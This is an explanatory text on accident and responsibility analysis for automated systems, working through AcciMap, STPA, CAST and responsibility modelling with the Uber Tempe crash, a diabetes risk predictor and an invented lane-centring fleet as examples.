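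Stanton, Salmon and colleagues published a much larger AcciMap of this crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. They started with an actor map, which shows the parties with a role in safety. The map has 19 actors on eight levels, because they added national committees and international influences to the usual six. They then examined what each actor had done or failed to do, and identified 39 decisions, actions and events. One of these came from a dispute in California, where regulators revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had no permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged Uber to test in his state. The analysis led to 21 recommendations, including international standards for road tests, fences on central reservations and a rule that drivers put their phones in the glovebox.

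An AcciMap can show that removing the second employee contributed to the crash. To trace overtrust, the analyst also needs to know what the managers believed when they removed that employee, but an AcciMap does not require finding this out.

### STAMP: what each controller believed

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) summarises this view of safety as a "dynamic control problem" rather than a problem of failing components. The Tempe car fits this description, since its driving system reported no faults during the trip and its braking followed the design.

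The basic unit of STAMP is a control loop. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. It chooses its actions using a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process and how the process will respond. A driver who supervises lane centring is a controller, and her process model might include the belief that the van will follow the next bend.

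In these terms, overtrust is a process model that overstates what the automated system can do. The error persists if the feedback that would correct it is missing, late or ignored. Sirgabsou and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a driver's trust in automation may depend on appropriate feedback. Each controller is usually part of a process that somebody else controls, so a fleet manager or a regulator can also have the wrong model of the levels below them.

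Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the model to a system that has not yet caused harm and may still be only a sketch. STPA has four steps, which the delivery drivers' lane-centring system can illustrate.

The analyst first states which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. Here the loss is death or injury, and one hazard is a van leaving its lane while nobody is steering. The analyst then draws the control structure, with downward arrows for instructions and upward arrows for feedback. If the fleet manager sets the shifts but never hears how often drivers have to correct the steering, an upward arrow will be missing, which is already a finding.

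The third step is to identify unsafe control actions, which take four general forms. The example here is a driver taking over the steering at a sharp bend.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | The driver lets the van run straight on |
| The action itself creates a hazard | She pulls the wheel so hard that the van enters the next lane |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | She steers after the van has crossed the line |
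| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | She lets go halfway round |

Finally, the analyst asks how each of these could happen. The driver might let the van continue because she believes, as in the earlier table of actors, that lane centring follows any bend. Months of driving on straight motorways would have given her no reason to doubt it. Each explanation suggests a requirement, such as a warning before any bend that the system cannot follow. Sirgabsou and colleagues adapted the same steps to psychological harm in automated cars. The method allows this because a loss is whatever the people concerned want to avoid. An analyst could also list a driver's false belief about the system as a hazard.

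Causal Analysis using Systems Theory (CAST) starts from a loss that has already happened. The analyst collects the facts and draws the control structure that should have prevented the loss. For each controller, the analyst asks what its task was, what it did, and why this seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, the analyst looks for problems that affected several controllers at once, such as poor communication or pressure to save money, and recommends changes.

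The table below sketches part of such an analysis for Tempe. The second column gives the belief that each controller's conduct suggests, because a crash report does not show beliefs directly.

| Controller | Apparent belief | Feedback it had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's software | The object will stay out of the car's path | Radar, laser and camera data | The object's earlier positions |
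| Operator | The car can manage while I look away | Her earlier trips, some alerts | An alert when the system held back braking |
| Uber's managers | One trained operator will stay attentive | Recordings, earlier violations | Regular review of the recordings |
| Arizona | A person in the car is enough | Very little | Any account of how Uber supervised that person |
| NHTSA | Developers will manage the risks voluntarily | A few self-assessments | Assessments from the rest, and a way to judge them |

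The operator's entry is the least certain. The NTSB found that she had completed her training and understood how the system worked, and it ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. The evidence fits two explanations. She may have known that the system could fail but not expected it to fail that night, or she may have given it no thought, which would be complacency without overtrust.

The managers' mistake is easier to identify. Their safety strategy depended on the operator watching when the software failed. According to research reviewed by the NTSB, people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber also had direct evidence that its operators weren't always watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule, even though it usually checked the recordings only after someone reported a possible violation.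 The managers therefore had the means to find out that they were overtrusting the combination of car and operator.

Uber made several changes to address these problems before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, so monitoring no longer depended on 16 supervisors finding time to watch the Tempe centre's 254 operators. Uber also put a second person back in the car. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which suggests that the technical conflict had been solvable. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

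### Why users rarely see the failures

Users sometimes get no feedback because failures are rare, as with the earlier driver whose system failed on 1 trip in 1,000. Even over 500 trips, her chance of seeing no failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, if failures are independent. She has a 30% chance of seeing exactly one and a 9% chance of seeing more. A manufacturer with 100,000 such users could see 100,000 × 500 × 0.001 = 50,000 failures, while about 61,000 of those users would have seen none and could honestly recommend the system to others.

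Failures usually cluster in particular conditions, which makes individual experience even less informative. The same system might fail only in low sun, when only one driver in ten regularly drives. If it fails on 1 in 100 of those drivers' trips, total failures are still 50,000. But 90% of all users see no failure, while fewer than 1% of the affected drivers get through 500 trips without one. The two groups would give very different but accurate accounts of the same product.

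The Tempe operator had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. If a dangerous error occurred on 1 run in 1,000, she would have had a 93% chance of never seeing it, while the fleet would have encountered it about 50 times.

A manufacturer can have data about its system and still not learn from it. It may receive no signal when a driver corrects the steering without thinking about it. The data it does collect can also be falsely reassuring. Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Someone who read only that list might have concluded that other people's driving was the main danger. The list could not show how often an operator had looked at a phone without a crash or incident following.

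Warnings should mostly go from those who can pool experience to those who cannot. The manufacturer has to warn drivers and fleet managers, because few of them will discover the problem in time. It also has to tell the regulator, whose official tests may involve fewer trips than a single driver makes in a year. A supplier that sees failures across several brands has to tell each manufacturer. Drivers also need a way to report back, since they may be the only ones who know they had to grab the wheel.

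A warning should also reach a driver before she has built up a long record of uneventful trips, and it should name the condition in which the system fails. After 500 such trips, she has some reason to think a general warning is exaggerated. She can learn when to be careful from "loses the lane in low sun", but not from "fails on 1 trip in 1,000". A manufacturer that chooses not to collect failure data cannot give either warning, so someone must also be responsible for collecting it.

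### Which method to use

Stanton and colleagues compared eight methods by applying them to the Tempe crash. Only AcciMap and CAST covered every level of the system, from equipment to government. AcciMap also reflected six of seven principles of how accidents happen, more than any other method. The exception was a system's gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice, which a static diagram cannot easily show. AcciMap came first for practicality and tied on methodological criteria with fault trees, an older technique that breaks an accident down into combinations of failures. Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap for a proposed British body that would investigate road collisions.

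Rasmussen devised both AcciMap and the seven principles, so Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that AcciMap's good score on them is perhaps no surprise. According to the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), the ratings rest on expert judgement of how suitable the methods are. Nobody measured whether one method prevents more accidents than another.

The choice of method depends mainly on timing and the question. STPA suits the period before a product goes on sale, and again before a software update that changes what the driver has to do. After an accident, AcciMap gives a quick overview of who was involved that people outside the field can read. CAST takes more work per actor but directly examines beliefs and feedback. A team with limited time could draw an AcciMap first, then apply CAST to the two or three actors whose mistaken expectations seem to have mattered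 most.

Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, analysed the published investigation reports on the Tempe crash in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. He sorted the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The epistemic domain, which concerns what people know and how they come to know it, is the closest to overtrust. These domains can prompt analysts to look in places that an AcciMap leaves them to think of themselves, but analysts still have to work out how the findings connect.

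### Whether two analysts would draw the same map

AcciMap has no built-in list of causes to choose from, which makes it flexible, but Stanton and colleagues warn that this may also lead different analysts to produce different maps. Analysts also decide which actors to include. Stanton and colleagues found little evidence on the reliability or validity of most of the eight methods, and called for studies of AcciMap in particular. Kate Branford had examined both questions in her 2007 doctoral thesis, and later co-wrote guidelines for AcciMap analysts that may reduce the variation between maps.

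STPA has a more structured procedure, but this does not guarantee consistent results. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Hulme and colleagues rated the reliability and validity of STPA and two other methods as weak to moderate. They tested reliability by comparing each analyst's results with that same analyst's earlier results, and agreement between different analysts could well be lower.

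Two published analyses of the Tempe crash differ because they used different evidence. Stanton and colleagues wrote before the NTSB's final report, relying on its preliminary report and news coverage. They stated that the road had no lighting and recommended better lighting. The NTSB later reported that five of the six nearby street lamps were working and lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. Stanton and colleagues also attributed the lack of emergency braking solely to the disabled Volvo system, but the NTSB found that Uber's software had also held back braking. An engineer working from the earlier map might have re-enabled the Volvo system but left the one-second delay in Uber's software.

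A team can test its consistency with little extra work by having two people map the same case separately. Suppose one lists 30 factors and the other 25, with 20 in common. They agree on 20 of the 35 factors they found between them, or 57%. The 15 factors that only one of them found are worth discussing, because in each case either one analyst missed something or the other made a weak inference. High agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove the map right, since two engineers with the same training may both overlook the same factor, such as the role of the windscreen fitter.

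### Whether a wide map lets everyone off

A common complaint about maps like these is that they spread blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. If 19 actors influenced a death, each can blame the other 18. A company's lawyer might welcome the approach in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, which Stanton and Salmon describe as moving the focus away from the driver and pedestrian towards "broader system influences that were necessary for the collision to occur".

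In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) cite the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who introduced the problem of many hands and observed that in such cases some people unfairly escape blame while others unfairly take it. An AcciMap can make this unfairness worse if every box is the same size. The lack of an international standard then looks as important as the disabled brakes, although it is much harder to show that a standard would have prevented the crash.

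But a map of causes shows only causal responsibility. Whether an actor deserves blame also depends on what it knew, what it could have done and what its role required. Under its regulations, the NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law prevents the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Anyone who wants to assign blame can consider these points for each actor on the map. Uber's managers deserve some blame because they knew that operators used their phones, had cameras in the cars and still removed the second employee. This does not excuse the operator, who broke a rule she had learned in training, and blaming the managers need not make her less blameworthy.

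It also helps to draw the map before anyone assigns blame, because people who fear blame may not report incidents. Ryan and colleagues argue that good safety practice needs a "just culture", in which people can report incidents openly without that fear. Uber encouraged its operators to report their own and their colleagues' violations, but the official penalty for using a phone at the wheel was dismissal. Nobody reported the Tempe operator. The threat of punishment had probably kept Uber's managers from getting some of the feedback they needed.

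Vagueness about who should act lets people avoid responsibility. Stanton and colleagues' recommendations include "Develop new standards for vehicle automation", which they address to national committees in general. The NTSB addressed each of its six recommendations to a named body: two to NHTSA, two to the state of Arizona, one to the association of motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. A mapper can do the same by naming, next to each factor, the party that should act on it and what it should do now. Ryan and colleagues go further and model the Tempe crash as a set of tasks, each linked to the actor it belonged to.

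## Assigning tasks and finding gaps in responsibility

A causal map lists what went wrong in an accident. To prevent the next one, someone has to turn each factor, such as "weak oversight", into a specific task and give it to a named party. One factor in the Tempe crash was that supervisors rarely watched the recordings of operators at the wheel. The matching task might be to watch 20 minutes of every operator's recordings each week and report any phone use. With 254 operators and 16 supervisors, this would take each supervisor more than five hours a week. For the reports to have any effect, someone with the power to take operators off the road would also need to read them.

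### The form of a responsibility claim

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, write every claim in the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI-based system, and the occurrence can be a decision, action, omission or consequence, such as a collision. An asterisk marks what a machine does or fails to do, to distinguish the software's omission* from an engineer's omission. "Responsible" must have one of four senses: role, causal, legal or moral.

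"Uber was responsible for the Tempe crash" could be meant in any of these senses, and each would need different evidence. Some actors cannot be responsible in all four. Software can have a task and cause a collision, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have duties, owe damages or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person. A company that says "the software was responsible" may be right about the cause, but it still has to say which person or institution should have prevented the failure.

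For causal responsibility, Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which an actor's conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Analysts choose the factors for an AcciMap differently, by asking whether the accident would have happened anyway. Suppose a windscreen fitter misaligns a van's camera and a programmer introduces a software fault, and either mistake alone would have made the van drift out of its lane. The van would still have drifted if only one of the mistakes had been avoided, so an analyst asking the AcciMap question would rule out both. Under NESS both are causes, because each completes a set of conditions that would have been sufficient without the other.

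Role responsibility covers tasks, moral duties and legal duties. Porter and colleagues give four criteria for assigning it fairly. The duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the actor's abilities and support, and not conflict with the actor's other duties. A duty to take over instantly from an automated car is not achievable for a driver. An engineer who must deliver a product on time and make sure it is safe may have conflicting duties.

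Porter and colleagues apply the form to an invented collision at sea. A remote operator sees that a crewless ship is heading for another vessel, but the connection drops before he can change course. The ship's software takes over and fails to identify the other vessel in time, partly because salt covers the cameras. The operator is not morally responsible for the missing control signal, because he had no way to send it. He might still be responsible for failing to raise an alarm, if he could have done so. The ship's owner could probably have foreseen that dirty cameras would make a collision more likely. If the occurrence were defined as "the collision", it would be much harder to separate what the operator could control from what he could not.

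### Responsibility modelling

Researchers drew diagrams of who holds which duty long before they applied them to AI. *Responsibility Modelling*, by Lock, Sommerville and Storer, traces the technique to 1993. They define a responsibility as an agent's duty to bring about, preserve or prevent a particular state of affairs. Their diagrams connect each responsibility to the agent who holds it and to the resources the agent needs, such as a vehicle or a list of names.

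They tried this on a plan for evacuating Carlisle, in northern England, during a flood. The plan had not said which agency should collect information about the evacuees, and this became obvious when somebody had to draw a line linking that responsibility to an agent. Sommerville's *Models for Responsibility Assignment* uses such models to find duties that nobody holds, duties that the wrong party holds, and actors with too many duties.

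A complete set of lines does not guarantee that the work will go well. Lock and colleagues therefore adapted HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts ask what would happen if each step of a process came late, never happened or otherwise went wrong. They applied it to a register of people at risk that the council shares with the emergency services. If the register is wrong, crews may look for people who are not there and miss others who need evacuating. In Cumbria, the county around Carlisle, several organisations used lists that left out people staying in caravan parks, so the parks appeared empty. A crew that accepted such a list without checking would be overtrusting another organisation's data.

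### Building the model

Ryan and colleagues combined this technique with the form used by Porter and colleagues. The resulting models contain actors, occurrences and resources. A resource is something an actor produces or relies on, such as a warning, a dataset or a software library. Five types of relation connect these elements. The examples below use the delivery drivers' lane-centring system.

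| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for | An actor has role, causal, legal or moral responsibility for an occurrence | The driver has the task of watching the road |
| Uses | An actor relies on a resource or an occurrence | The driver uses the low-sun warning |
| Subordinate to | One element ranks below another | The driver is subordinate to the fleet manager |
| Acts as | One element takes the place of another | A shift leader acts as fleet manager at weekends |
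| Association | Any other connection | The warning goes with a test report |

Ryan and colleagues added the relation "uses" to the earlier notation. It is the most helpful relation for tracing overtrust because every "uses" line marks where someone depends on work they may not have checked.

The team builds the model by starting with the system in use and working backwards. It lists the main actors, then the occurrences and resources that matter during operation, including legal duties and safety standards. It then works out which development tasks these depend on. For example, the driver uses a low-sun warning, so somebody must have decided when it appears, using test results from somewhere. Finally, the team gives each relation a type and draws the diagram. Ryan and colleagues recommend a team of specialists suited to the system, such as safety engineers, machine-learning engineers, lawyers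 and, for a medical system, clinicians.

Lock and colleagues' standard questions help identify the resources. They cover what information someone needs to carry out a responsibility, where it comes from, how it reaches them, what they record, and what happens if the information is missing, inaccurate, incomplete, late or early. For example, a fleet manager who has to decide which routes suit lane centring would need the manufacturer's test results but may never have seen them.

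In a model of a system that has not yet caused harm, most lines show tasks and duties. After an accident, the team marks which tasks went wrong and changes some of the lines to show causal, legal or moral responsibility.

### Seven words for finding faults

The team then goes through the occurrences using seven guidewords, each prompting members to imagine a particular kind of failure. All seven can reveal faults that lead people to overtrust a system.

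| Guideword | What it means | Example from lane centring |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | The task happens but falls short | The dealer shows drivers how to switch the system on but not where it fails |
| Misassigned | The wrong actor has the task | A fleet manager without test data decides which roads are safe for it |
| Overloaded | An actor has too much to do | The driver watches the road, follows the delivery app and judges whether the camera can see the lines |
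| Duplicated or conflicting | Two actors do the same or similar work, perhaps inconsistently | The handbook requires hands on the wheel, but an advertisement shows them off it |
| Missing | Nobody does the task | Agency drivers start after the training day, and nobody tells them about the limits |
| Early, late or out of order | The task happens at the wrong time | Drivers hear about low sun after three months of easy trips |
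| Incorrect | The task goes wrong in some other way | The dashboard shows lane centring as active after it has switched off |

Giving two parties the same check can let more faults through than giving it to one, if each overtrusts the other. Suppose a workshop and a fleet manager both have to check the vans' cameras, and a careful check finds 90% of faults. If the workshop knew that nobody else would check, and so checked every van, it would miss 10% of the faults. If instead each relies on the other and checks only half the vans, chosen at random, each finds 45% of the faults. Together they miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, which is three times as many as the workshop would miss alone.

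Resources need the same treatment, because an actor can do a task properly with a bad input. In an example from Ryan and colleagues, software has the task of looking out for pedestrians, and a safety driver has the task of intervening when it issues a warning. If the warning is late, the driver will probably be late too. After a collision, the software has only causal responsibility, while the driver may face blame or a criminal charge.

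For each fault, the team records how it could affect safety and what would reduce the risk. This may mean changing a task, moving it to another actor or adding a new task. The team should also check new tasks against the guidewords, since added work can overload whoever receives it.

### The Tempe crash as a set of duties

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on the Tempe crash. They listed the accident report's main findings, the actor each one concerned, that actor's duties, and what the courts had decided. "Compliance duties", as they use the term, come from training, safety standards and good engineering practice. Ignoring a compliance duty can lead to sanctions even if the duty isn't required by law.

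| Finding | Actor | Compliance duty | Legal duty | Contributed to the crash | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver did not pay attention | Safety driver | Follow her training | Yes | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of the driver's attention | Uber | None identified | None | Yes | Not tested |
| Poor risk analysis | Uber | Good practice in risk assessment | None known | Yes | Not tested |
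| Automatic braking off | Uber | Good practice in risk assessment | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Weak safety culture | Uber | Good safety practice | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Pedestrian's behaviour | Pedestrian | Not applicable | Crossed illegally | Yes | None |
| Little state or federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Not available | Not available | Yes | None |
| Emergency response | Emergency services | Not applicable | Yes | No | None |

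Only the safety driver was convicted. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court without admitting liability, so no court decided whether Uber had breached a duty in any of its four rows. Ryan and colleagues consider the settlement a missed opportunity to test civil liability for such systems. The entries on legal duties are their interpretation, and a court might have found duties that they did not.

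The row about monitoring the driver is most closely connected with overtrust, and Ryan and colleagues found neither a compliance duty nor a legal duty for it. The driver had a legal duty to stay attentive, but Uber had no known duty to check whether she did. A causal map would list both failures, and adding the duties shows that rules required only one of these tasks.

Ryan and colleagues also drew two diagrams of the crash, one showing the tasks as they stood beforehand and the other adding the faults. In the second, "Warning of collision*" became "(Late) Warning of collision*", and the risk analysis was marked "(Insufficient)". The lines connect poor risk analysis to the performance of the driving system, the late warning and the driver's late intervention. Shortfalls in other people's work had increased the burden on the driver, but the courts punished only her.

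Moral responsibility was harder to assign. Ryan and colleagues held Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but only causally responsible for the poor risk analysis. They reasoned that staff were under pressure to deliver and discouraged from raising concerns, so the poor analysis may not have been voluntary. This is a better excuse for individual engineers than for Uber, since its managers could have protected staff who raised concerns.

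Ryan, Porter and colleagues changed their approach in a 2025 revision, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*. They ask whether an actor is answerable, meaning whether it is fair to ask that actor to justify its conduct. An answerable actor may have a good justification and deserve no blame. The team thought this suited safety work better than terms that can sound like condemnation. Under the new approach, Uber is morally answerable as an institution, and its staff can cite the pressure they were under. Elaine Herzberg, whom the earlier diagrams left out because she had no task in the system, now appears as one of the causes. The same team can therefore classify the same conduct differently depending on which idea of moral responsibility it uses.

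### A diabetes predictor

The second example is a system that Ryan and colleagues are developing. It predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of developing a related condition, or of having an event such as a heart attack, within six months. The clinician sees the prediction during a consultation, along with the patient data that most influenced it, such as body mass index. The prediction serves as a second opinion that she is free to reject.

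The model starts many years before the consultation, when clinic staff enter patient records. The developer trains the predictor on those records, using software tools from several suppliers. A regulator approves medical devices, and another body publishes the clinical guidelines that help the developer define high and low risk. Ryan and colleagues then applied the guidewords and published part of the analysis.

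| Task | Who holds it | Fault | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop software tools | Software suppliers | Insufficient: bugs in tools of unknown quality | Assess the tools |
| Maintain patient records | Clinic staff | Insufficient: missing values, uneven coverage | Check the data and compensate where possible |
| Train and test the predictor | Developer | Insufficient: inconsistent or misleading predictions | Use explanations, follow patients' progress |
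| Train and test the predictor | Developer | Conflict: a wrong prediction affects the clinician's decision | As above, and put clinical expertise first |
| Train and test the predictor | Developer | Conflict: a correct prediction contradicts the clinician | As above, and put clinical expertise first |
| Decide on treatment | Clinician | Incorrect: wrong treatment because of a wrong prediction | Talk to the patient, use explanations, put clinical expertise first |
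| Generate explanations | Predictor | Insufficient: little insight into the prediction | Talk to the patient, put clinical expertise first |

The analysis found tasks that nobody was responsible for. Nobody was checking the quality of the software tools, some of which were not designed for safety-critical use. Bugs could remain after development and affect the predictions, and the developer could not test every possible combination of patient data. In the 2024 model, nobody was responsible for defining good practice for developing medical AI either. The 2025 revision gives that task to the health regulator.

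Under four of the seven remedies, the clinician is meant to put her own expertise first. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra work could overload clinicians and lengthen consultations, and that the predictor might add to a clinician's burden of risk instead of reducing it. Automation bias also weakens a person's own checking, so a remedy that depends on the clinician's independent judgement may fail when the prediction has already swayed her. The explanations may not help her, because some patient data can have a similar influence whether the predictor indicates high or low risk.

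The 2025 revision follows one fault in more detail. The training data contained about 20 times as many records from patients with low deprivation as from patients with high deprivation. About 15% of values were missing for the high-deprivation patients, compared with about 5% for the low-deprivation patients. Possible reasons include differences between clinics and difficulty getting healthcare in poorer areas.

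An overall accuracy figure could hide the effect. Suppose the predictor is right for 90% of less deprived patients and 70% of more deprived ones. If the developer tests it on patients in the same 20 to 1 proportion, it will be right for about 89% overall. A clinician in a poor district who reads that figure would expect about 11 wrong predictions per 100 patients, when the true number could be closer to 30.

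The staff kept the records to treat patients, and none of them had the task of collecting data for AI. The developer reused the records later. Thousands of missed entries affect the predictor, but a single one makes almost no difference, so it would be unfair to blame any one clinic for the result. Ryan and colleagues instead add a new task, compensating for bias, and assign it to the developer, which has the skills to estimate missing values. The developer cannot remove the bias completely, but it can justify the remaining risk if it has reduced the risk as far as possible and told regulators and clinicians what remains.

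Ryan and colleagues cite a philosophical argument by Munch and co-authors that leaving a responsibility gap open can spare individuals unfair blame and relieve them of difficult decisions. Ryan and colleagues reject this as a reason to leave gaps open, because they want to prevent harm and keep people out of positions where they could be blamed unfairly. The patient records partly support both sides. Nobody deserved blame for the missing values, but patients would have been worse off if no one had taken on the task of dealing with those values.

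### How well the method works

The Tempe models use the findings of a finished investigation, and the team had already identified problems with the diabetes training data in earlier work. The two examples therefore show that the notation can express such problems, but not that another team would discover them by using it. Ryan and colleagues report positive initial feedback from experts and say that a formal study with industrial safety practitioners, or a trial on a real system, would be valuable.

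A controlled test would be fairly simple to design. Two groups of engineers could examine the same unfamiliar system, one using the guidewords and the other using its usual risk assessment. A separate panel could then count the unassigned or impossible tasks each group found and check whether people within each group agreed. The engineers would probably agree least about blame, since Ryan and colleagues say that judgements of moral responsibility may be highly subjective.

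The diagrams also depend on careful readers. *Formalising responsibility modelling for automatic analysis* describes informal modelling as not rigorous enough for automated analysis and sets out a more formal version. Automated analysis could help with large models, where people might overlook an empty box, but software cannot judge whether a driver has too much to do unless somebody has defined the limit.

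Whoever draws the model has some power over the people in it. *Modelling in Practice*, a book chapter that models how the book itself was produced, warns that such modelling has political effects and that an account is "never neutral". A manufacturer could assign the driver the task "monitor the system at all times" and later use the diagram in court as proof that she had accepted it. Ryan and colleagues propose using the models as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Drivers and clinicians should therefore see the model and be able to object to it before the company submits it. An assessor could apply the four criteria for fair duties and reject a task that nobody could perform.

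### What a RACI chart leaves out

Many organisations already record duties in a RACI chart. For each task, the chart lists the person who does the work (responsible), the person who answers for the result (accountable), the people who give advice beforehand (consulted) and those who hear about it (informed). Here is an invented example for lane centring.

| Task | Test engineer | Safety manager | Fleet manager | Driver |
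|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the system in low sun | R | A | I | |
| Teach drivers about its limits | C | | A, R | I |
| Watch the road | | | A | R |

The chart fits on one page and takes a minute to explain. It separates doing a task (R) from answering for it (A), which a responsibility model might not do unless the analyst draws both. A common rule gives each task exactly one A, so that two managers don't each assume the other is in charge. A row without an R is a task that nobody has been assigned to do. The chart may be enough for a small team working on a single project.

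In the 2025 revision, Ryan and colleagues argue that RACI charts cannot handle more detailed kinds of responsibility, such as those in the supply chain for machine learning or those that matter for legal liability. The sample chart also does not show what the fleet manager learns when someone "informs" him. If he receives a 90-page test report a month after the training day, the training will have failed even though every row has an R and an A. In a responsibility model, the report would be a resource with a "uses" line to the fleet manager, and the team would use the guidewords to ask whether it was late or insufficient.

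The chart has no column for the software, although the software has the task of warning the driver. An organisation could add one, but putting an "A" in it would be a mistake because software cannot answer for anything. The chart also omits the camera supplier and the windscreen fitter, since project charts tend to include only the people the project manager can instruct. The "A" for watching the road does not show whether the fleet manager can see what drivers do, or whether a court would hold him liable.

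A team can use both by building the responsibility model first, correcting the faults it finds, and then putting the agreed tasks into a RACI chart for daily use. Each row should refer to the part of the model that explains what the person needs for the task. A team that starts with the chart will probably fill every cell with whoever is available, and may not notice that some of them lack the information or authority they need.

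### When to do it again

Responsibilities change when the system changes. Lock and colleagues recommend periodic reviews and a comparison of the model before and after any major or unexpected change. A software update can change what users have to do, giving thousands of people a new task overnight. For example, an update might let the delivery drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

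| Actor | Task before the update | Task after the update | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Hold the wheel and correct the steering | Watch the road and take the wheel when necessary | Late: she has to reach for the wheel first |
| Software | Warn her when her hands leave the wheel | Warn her when her eyes leave the road | Insufficient: the camera may not see through sunglasses |
| Fleet manager | Teach drivers to hold the wheel | Teach drivers when to take it | Missing: nobody tells him about the update |
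| Manufacturer | Explain the hands-on rule in the handbook | Explain the hands-free rule | Conflict: the printed handbook still has the old rule |

The van may also receive the update before others in the fleet, so a driver who changes vans has a different task on Tuesday than she had on Monday. The manufacturer can prevent most of these faults by revising the model before releasing the update, and by delaying the release until each actor has what they need for the new task. If it revised the model only after the release, drivers would have to learn their new duties while driving.

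A change may matter even if it leaves the user's instructions alone. If the developer retrains the diabetes predictor on new records, the clinician's task will look the same, but the predictor may now perform poorly for a different group of patients. A new supplier, a new type of user or a change in the law can also shift a duty or remove information that someone relied on. A reasonable rule is to repeat the analysis whenever a change affects what any actor must do, what they know, or whose work they depend on. An update that only corrects a spelling mistake in a menu does not need a new analysis.

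The team should then ask people what they do in practice as well as read their job descriptions. After Uber removed the note-taker from its test cars, a model with only official tasks would have shown every duty still covered. But a second person could also have told the operator to put her phone away, though that was not part of the job. A revised model would have needed to include that task, with no actor linked to it.

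## Testing whether each party can carry its responsibility

A task assigned to a named party can still go undone because that party is unable to do it. Porter and colleagues listed achievability among their criteria for a fair duty. An assessor can check it by asking, for each assignment, whether the party has the knowledge, time, means, authority and incentive to do the task. The table applies these five conditions to two tasks from the delivery drivers' lane-centring system, again with invented answers.

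| Condition | Question | Driver: take over when the van leaves its lane | Fleet manager: keep drivers off unsuitable roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the party know what to do and when? | Partly: nobody has told her about low sun | No: he has not seen the test results |
| Time | Can the party act before harm occurs? | Not in a sharp bend | Yes: he plans routes the day before |
| Means | Does the party have the skill, tools and attention? | Partly: her attention drifts on long, easy trips | No: his route planner does not show bends |
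| Authority | May the party act, and will others comply? | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive | Does the party gain by doing the task? | Partly: she could get hurt, but slower trips cost her pay | No: his bonus depends on punctual deliveries |

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another, since a driver who knows everything about the system but has no time to act will still crash. If she met each of the five conditions in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, she would meet all five in only about 59% (0.9⁵). A "yes" on any condition also needs evidence. A signed training form shows that the fleet manager attended the course, but he may still be unable to name a road where the system fails.

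When a party fails the test, whoever assigned the task can supply what is missing or give the task to somebody else. The fleet manager could do his task if he had the test results, a better route planner and a different bonus. Nobody can give the driver more time to react once the van starts to leave its lane in a bend, so that part of the task has to go to the manufacturer, which could make the van slow down before bends the software cannot follow.

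The same test helps in judging blame after a crash, but the assessor also has to consider the driver's earlier choices. A driver who had no time to react does not deserve blame for failing to react, though she may deserve it for an earlier choice that left her without time, such as picking up her phone. If her mind wandered after an hour of watching the van steer itself, she may not have made such a choice.

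### How far a van travels while its driver reacts

At 110 km/h, a van covers about 31 metres every second. In the Tempe crash, the operator took roughly a second to turn the wheel after she looked up. A driver who is reading also needs time to notice a problem and look up. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, add that a few seconds of distraction can make drivers lose awareness of the road and of what the automation is doing, and that they need time to regain it.

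The table below therefore includes longer takeover times. These times are assumptions, and so is the braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, which represents hard braking on a dry road.

| Takeover time | Distance before braking starts | Total stopping distance | Warning needed before a stationary obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 m | 97 m | 3.2 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 61 m | 128 m | 4.2 seconds |
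| 5 seconds | 153 m | 219 m | 7.2 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 306 m | 372 m | 12.2 seconds |

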